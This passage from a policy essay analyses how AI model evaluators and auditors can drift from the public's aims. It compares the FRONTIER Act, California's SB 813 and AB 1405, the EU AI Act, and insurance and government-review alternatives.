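The American institute changed more. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and its director spoke of advancing "the science of AI safety", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 a new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

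| Institute | Asked to look for before 2025 | Asked to look for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control | Mainly security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, but not bias or freedom of speech |
| United States | Safety risks in new models, with work on standards for testing and for identifying AI-generated content | Mainly national-security risks, including risks from foreign models |

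These changes are examples of the coalitional drift that Shepsle described. An evaluator that kept testing for bias under a British contract would have diverged from the government's aims even though its own work had not changed. Both governments announced the new remits publicly, and the American change followed an election, so these are changes in public policy and not evidence that developers captured either institute.

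Much of the technical work continued. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had worked with the American institute for more than a year on tests of cyber and chemical-biological capabilities, a period that includes the renaming. The institute also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that the company had missed, so it had not stopped looking for faults in American products.

However, as part of CAISI's new remit, the government also told it to protect American companies from foreign rules that it considers burdensome. An official arguing abroad that American developers need less regulation might not welcome a bad report about one of them. In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models that included how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. That may be reasonable to measure. So far this is only a risk, but an institute that both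 evaluates developers and protects American ones could find it easier to publish bad news about a foreign developer than a domestic one.

The institutes' remits affect private evaluators because the institutes also buy and fund their work. If the British institute pays for work on loss of control and not on bias, evaluators will tend to hire people who can study loss of control. A later government that cared about bias might then find that few evaluators still had the skills to test for it.

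### A small field without measurements

The same few organisations often work with both oversight bodies and AI developers. SecureBio, which works for both CAISI and the EU AI Office, is also reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish the review. If SecureBio learned something from the review that was relevant to its work for the EU AI Office, confidentiality might prevent it from telling that office.

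Evaluators' staff also overlap. Ryan Greenblatt worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a Redwood employee under contract to METR, and by late November METR's website listed him among its own technical staff. If an agency asked Redwood to check METR's work, or the reverse, close colleagues would be judging each other. They might do it honestly, but they would probably share many assumptions about what to look for.

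There is also no systematic record that would show whether evaluators are becoming more lenient. METR's redaction statements help readers of individual reports, but nobody appears to collect the same facts for every inspection. An oversight body could start by recording the access each evaluator requested and received, which doesn't require understanding the tests.

Such a record could show whether developers punish evaluators for critical reports. Suppose developers granted everything an evaluator asked for in 16 of 20 inspections that followed a favourable report, but in only 10 of 20 that followed a critical one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten, so even 40 inspections would provide only weak evidence. METR's own list contains 22 inspections over three and a half years, so several evaluators would have to share their records, including the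 requests that developers refused.

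## What laws and proposals do about divergence

METR got much better terms from Anthropic than from OpenAI because each developer decided what to allow. A law could take some of these decisions away from developers. The most detailed American attempt at such a law is still a bill, and California's two new laws leave audits optional, so this section mostly compares what the texts would do if officials used them well.

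### Where the American texts stand

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two tiers of inspection. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which would judge whether the framework is good enough.

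A developer has to pass both thresholds to be covered, so a company that had spent $30 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would need neither kind of inspection. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, thinks heavy research spending should be enough by itself for a developer to be covered, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to California's plans.

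By mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said a package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

California's governor issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq reports that the order brings the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027, and that the register of auditors should open in 2027 instead of 2029. In November, four experts convened by the order recommended making independent testing compulsory, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

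The California legislature hasn't acted on this yet. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed mandatory safety evaluations, and that Gov. Newsom wants agencies to start preparing before any such bill passes. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, also supports independent verification.

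If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, California probably couldn't make verification compulsory. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in this area, including third-party audits for catastrophic risks. According to Saxena, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control. SB 813 might survive in its present form because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

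Developers would benefit from one set of rules. But if a federal official licensed weak auditors, no state could compensate by requiring stricter inspections.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its IVO from those with a licence. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bans payment that depends on the result and bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It applies neither ban to IVOs, although they make the more important judgement. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences and write the conflict-of-interest rules, and could add similar bans for IVOs.

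Even with that ban, an IVO would know that the developer could replace it. Suppose five licensed IVOs find and report 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of serious faults. If the government assigned them at random, they would report 80% on average. If every developer could identify the most lenient IVO and hired it, the figure would be 70%. Withdrawing that IVO's licence would raise the figure only to 75%, because developers would move to the next most lenient.

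California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. They had already heard one reason to do so at a state Senate hearing in October, where Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, as CalMatters reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, praised the experts' section on IVOs but noted that it explicitly leaves the legislature to decide who pays auditors and who selects them. He found that encouraging, and it may well be, since the legislature can still get it right, but the evidence from other industries bears most directly on these two choices.

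One of the experts' proposals would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. This could discourage careful auditing. If a shallow inspection costs $100,000 and a deep one $200,000, a 10% surcharge raises the extra cost of the deep one from $100,000 to $110,000. A flat yearly charge on each developer could raise the same money without making deep inspections more expensive.

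Under the EU AI Act, who chooses the evaluator depends on the system. The Commission appoints experts to evaluate general-purpose models, and the developer has no say in the choice. For certain high-risk systems, mainly some that identify people by their physical features, the company can choose its own notified body. It must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about negative results. These rules make it harder for a company to try a second auditor after the first one refuses, but they don't stop it from picking a lenient one at the start.

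The White House accord is voluntary, and it didn't stop OpenAI from choosing all four of its assessors in November and negotiating their terms.

Rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit are also weak. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted law only forbids auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, according to CalMatters, so they can apply as soon as it ends. The law is stricter about people who move from the company to the auditor. Mondaq reports that an auditor can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

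### Who sees the findings first

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report at least once every six months, and could report more often if it thought the risks justified it. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This is one of the best provisions in the bill, because the developer could not negotiate over a finished report before officials read it.

A developer could still negotiate over a draft. OpenAI's comments on the draft of the Hugging Face investigation led the researchers to change some of its tone and emphasis, and the bill doesn't forbid an independent verification organization (IVO) from sharing a draft with a developer in the same way. However, IVOs and developers must keep the material supporting each report for five years, and the Under Secretary can ask to see it. The regulations should say that this material includes drafts and correspondence.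 Officials could then compare versions, as the Boeing investigators could with the company's emails.

The exchange after a report is less well designed. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the problems. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, but it need not send this opinion to anyone but the developer, which passes it on to the Under Secretary by day 30. The developer may hold an unfavourable opinion for nine days before the government sees it. Requiring the IVO to copy in the government would fix this.

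In yearly compliance audits, the auditor reports to the developer. One clause requires the developer to send the government a redacted copy of the report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to also send the government an unredacted copy. Congress would need to settle which clause applies.

California's officials may not see the findings. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. Under SB 813, IVOs report every year to the state and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found in any particular model. An auditor has to keep its reports for ten years, so the state could probably obtain one by investigating a complaint, but it would first need to suspect a problem.

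SB 813 also gives developers a reason to want a favourable audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had it audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that expects a bad report can choose not to hire an IVO. The audits that take place would then tend to cover companies that expect good reports, so even a long run of good results would be weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

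Public versions of reports matter too, because outside researchers found most of the weaknesses in the EU's platform audits by reading the published reports. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact trade secrets and a few other kinds of information but requires them to describe and justify each redaction. If a federal or state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the original. METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, but it has no official to appeal to.

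### What happens after a bad report

In Gujarat, heavily polluting plants cut their pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must answer an IVO's recommendations in writing or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require the developer to carry them out. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the recommendations could end up with a lot of force or almost none.

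The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can last up to 45 days at first and then be extended for renewable periods of 90 days. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Many findings would be more serious than a paperwork problem but less serious than an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. This would also reduce the developer's incentive to keep findings quiet, which is very strong if the only serious response to a finding is a shutdown.

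### Who repeats the work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may at any time order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. SB 813 has no equivalent provision.

The bill sets no minimum number of back-checks, so an unsympathetic official could order none for years without breaking any rule. Gujarat's regulator similarly adopted random assignment but left out the site visits. The bill also doesn't specify who pays for back-checks or require a different IVO to do them. The Under Secretary can tell the developer to obtain the extra assessment, in which case the developer might choose who repeats the work.

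Proper back-checking would be quite cheap. If the bill covered five very large developers and each received two reports a year, there would be ten reports a year. Gujarat's rate of 20% would mean back-checking two of them, but with so few reports, an official might sensibly check four or five.

None of these texts requires an auditor to show that it can find a planted fault. To get a federal licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would then have to find every part adequate. An official with few specialists would struggle to judge that from a document, and a poorly qualified applicant could hire someone to write a good plan. California's criteria likewise concern expertise, methods and independence.

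The Under Secretary could add a practical test without going back to Congress, since the bill leaves the application requirements to regulation and allows expert panels to advise on licences. Officials would learn more from giving every applicant the same set of doctored models to examine than from asking for longer descriptions of methodology.

### What ends a licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must lose its licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

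The text of that last ground doesn't mention incidents, so the Under Secretary could use a second assessment to find that a verified model was inadequately safe before anyone was hurt. This would avoid the weakness of a licence based on outcomes, which works badly because serious incidents are so rare. The back-check power therefore matters more than it seems to, since without it this ground would hardly ever apply.

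The standard leaves much to judgement. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe with $10 trillion in harm. It passes if the chance of the catastrophe is below 0.5%. An IVO that estimates 0.2% would approve the model and one that estimates 1% would not, and no test available today could show which estimate was right. An IVO that wanted to please its client could choose a low estimate of the risk, or a high estimate of the benefits, without leaving the range it could honestly defend.

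As an exception, an IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the failure in a report, had recommended an adequate remedy, and can show that the failure happened because the developer didn't apply that remedy. This is fair, and it gives the IVO a financial reason to report problems in writing. But it also gives the IVO a reason to list every weakness it can think of. If only two of a report's 40 warnings are serious, officials who can't tell which ones may act on the wrong ones or on none.

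The requirement to recommend an adequate remedy for each problem limits this tactic somewhat. A rule that IVOs rank their warnings and assign probabilities to the main ones would also limit it somewhat. Officials could score those probabilities later.

An IVO would face almost no penalty other than losing its licence. The bill would fine only developers for breaking the verification rules, although it forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything important. Licensed IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the person suing would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

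Immunity is defensible because an IVO with a few dozen staff couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and the prospect of being sued over one might keep every competent organisation out of the market. Since the IVO couldn't pay the full damages anyway, immunity removes less deterrence than it appears to. But it also gives insurers no reason to check the IVO's work. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

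Revocation may be hard to use in a small market. If two IVOs each inspect three developers, revoking one licence leaves half the industry without an inspector. In 2005, American prosecutors deferred a criminal case against the audit firm KPMG over tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four big firms to three. An IVO that knows it is hard to replace has less reason to fear revocation. The Under Secretary might decide that a weak auditor is better than none and avoid the finding that would force a revocation.

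SB 813 gives California six grounds to consider for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, including conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and conduct that calls the IVO's competence into question. None of them concerns whether the models the IVO assessed turned out to be safe. This avoids punishing an IVO for bad luck, but an IVO with poor tests could keep its designation for a long time if its records are good.

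Under California's AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors can't retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. This gives the state a useful source of warnings, because an auditor's own staff are most likely to know if it was lenient with a client.

### The case for competing verifiers

The FRONTIER Act and California's IVOs both draw on the idea of regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have developed. In such a market, the government chooses the outcomes it wants and requires companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who compete to find the best way of achieving those outcomes. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of California's four experts. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would inspect.

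The best argument for this approach is speed. An agency that writes a list of tests into a regulation may need a year to change it, while the technology keeps changing and a private verifier could update its tests within a week. Competition should also reward better methods, and the government only has to judge whether the verifiers achieve the outcome. Fathom says the FRONTIER Act would create a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

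Scholl, a critic of these markets, objects that competition would reward leniency because developers are the customers. Chile's vehicle inspections support his objection, since pass rates rose when a second firm entered a town. The threat of losing a licence could outweigh the temptation to be lenient, but only if the government catches enough concealed faults. Suppose an IVO has two clients, each worth 7.6 million in future surplus, and reporting a serious fault would raise the chance of losing one of them by 50 percentage points. Reporting would then cost the IVO 3.8 million on average. Losing its licence would cost it both clients, or 15.2 million, so the government would have to catch at least a quarter of concealed faults to make reporting worthwhile. Frequent back-checks might achieve that rate, but waiting for disasters would fall far short of it.

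Random assignment could stop IVOs from competing on leniency, but Scholl argues that it also removes their reason to compete on anything else, since an IVO gets the same amount of work whether it is good or bad. This is a weakness in the simplest kind of random assignment, and bonuses for accuracy, like those in Gujarat, may be one way to address it.

Another option is to give better auditors a larger share of the draw. Suppose three IVOs find 90%, 75% and 60% of planted faults. If each does a third of the inspections, they find 75% on average. If the best does 60% of the inspections, the middle one 30% and the weakest 10%, the average rises to 82.5%, and the best IVO earns six times as much as the weakest. Developers still can't influence who inspects them. IVOs would then compete on how well they find faults, which is what the public wants from them, provided somebody keeps creating new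 planted faults to test them.

This would keep most of what Hadfield and Clark want from a market. The government would need more expertise than their supporters tend to emphasise, because it would have to run the draw and the tests.

### An auditor for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the audits and another body to check their work. Their four AI Assurance Levels are meant to show readers of an audit how much confidence it justifies. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers in general should start at the first level and the most advanced should soon reach the second. Most of the tools for the highest level don't exist yet.

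Labels like these would help an oversight body with little expertise. "No serious problems found" means much less from an auditor that saw only what the company chose to show it than from one that could search the company's records. According to the California Assembly, an early version of SB 813 had a slightly similar system, with minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety well beyond that. The enacted law includes neither set of standards.

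The levels describe what an auditor could see and how hard the auditor would be to deceive, but not whether it wanted to find problems. An IVO could have excellent access, earn a high level and still soften its report to keep the client. The second part of the proposal, the body that inspects auditors, therefore matters more for goal divergence. The American accounting inspections are evidence that such a body can work when its inspectors understand the subject.

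Few people could do this for AI, but the job is small enough that a government unable to staff it probably shouldn't be licensing auditors. Two engineers could check the files behind each report for abandoned lines of inquiry and for wording that changed between drafts. If both spent four weeks on each of ten reports a year, the work would take 80 person-weeks, or fewer than two full-time staff.

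The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary access to the files but no duty to read them. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The report would have to cover how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and what threatens their independence, but not whether their findings are right. The office could also use the report to start a record of the access that IVOs requested and developers refused.

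### Insurers as inspectors

The Institute for Law and AI has proposed compulsory insurance as another way to get honest inspections. If developers had to insure against the harm their models cause, insurers would lose money by underestimating the danger. An auditor working for an insurer would therefore have a client that wants an accurate assessment before it sets a price. Insurers could also charge careless developers more.

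For ordinary harms, this seems to me too strong a claim to dismiss.

 An insurer that pays out for data breaches every month soon learns which developers are careless.

Catastrophes are different because they can cost more than any insurer could pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1.01 billion a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $11 million. The insurer would therefore price in only about 1% of the expected harm and direct its inspectors mostly to the smaller accident. Insurers also compete for customers, so they might inspect less to win business and hope nothing goes wrong before the policy ends.

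Insurance could therefore add a well-motivated inspector for moderate harms, but for the largest harms, it can't replace an inspector that works for the public. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 813 requires insurance.

### Review inside government

Rep. Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and has said third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that cites the Washington Examiner. Government inspectors have no clients to lose and can see classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. A state can also build a larger team than the best-known private evaluators have, as the UK did with its AI Security Institute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce is also expected to recognise an imminent catastrophe, which is hard to do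 without experts.

The same newsletter warns of a bottleneck if a few assessors with long waiting lists decide who can release a model. The warning is mainly about the private market the FRONTIER Act would create, but a single agency could be an even narrower bottleneck. An agency's aims can also change after an election, as the remits of the British and American institutes did. At the FAA, managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. Moving inspection into government removes the auditor's commercial motive but leaves the other kinds of divergence in place.

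A government team would be most valuable as the second inspector. It could repeat a few of the IVOs' assessments each year and use its own trusted results to score theirs. The FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly allow this. The Under Secretary can read the IVO's files and order another assessment, but the bill doesn't expressly give government staff access to the model for routine repeat assessments. Adding that access to the bill would probably do more to keep IVOs honest than adding more conflict-of-interest rules.

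### The texts and the four routes of drift

The bill deals best with technology that outgrows an auditor's mandate. IVOs must plan for changes in the technology, can lose their licence for using obsolete methods, and must report within seven days if new information invalidates an earlier finding. However, the Under Secretary can only raise, not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which developers the bill covers. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with computing power below the threshold, Congress would have to lower the threshold to cover it.

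Laws and proposals offer much less protection against a change in the oversight body's own aims. State attorneys general can opt in to receive reports, and SB 813 sends IVOs' yearly reports to the legislature as well as the agency, so more than one set of officials would notice some changes. SB 813 also requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies, who have useful knowledge but would be helping to write the criteria for their own companies' inspectors.

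| Route of drift | Provisions that help | What no text covers |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor moves towards the developer | FRONTIER Act: simultaneous reports, independence findings, optional back-checks. California: no pay by result, whistleblower protection. EU: experts the Commission appoints | Compulsory back-checks by an auditor the developer didn't choose; an explanation when a developer drops a critical auditor |
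| The auditor moves towards its own aims | FRONTIER Act: loss of licence for seriously departing from the approved plan | Disclosure of research, publicity or lobbying that competes with the required tests; a penalty for needless alarm |
| The oversight body's aims change | FRONTIER Act: public versions of reports, copies for state attorneys general, yearly review of the auditor market. California: IVO reports to the legislature | A duty on officials to explain why they ignored a serious finding |
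| The technology outgrows the mandate | FRONTIER Act: plans for updating methods, loss of licence for obsolete ones, reports within seven days of a change. California: regular review of criteria | Regular tests of each auditor on newly planted faults |
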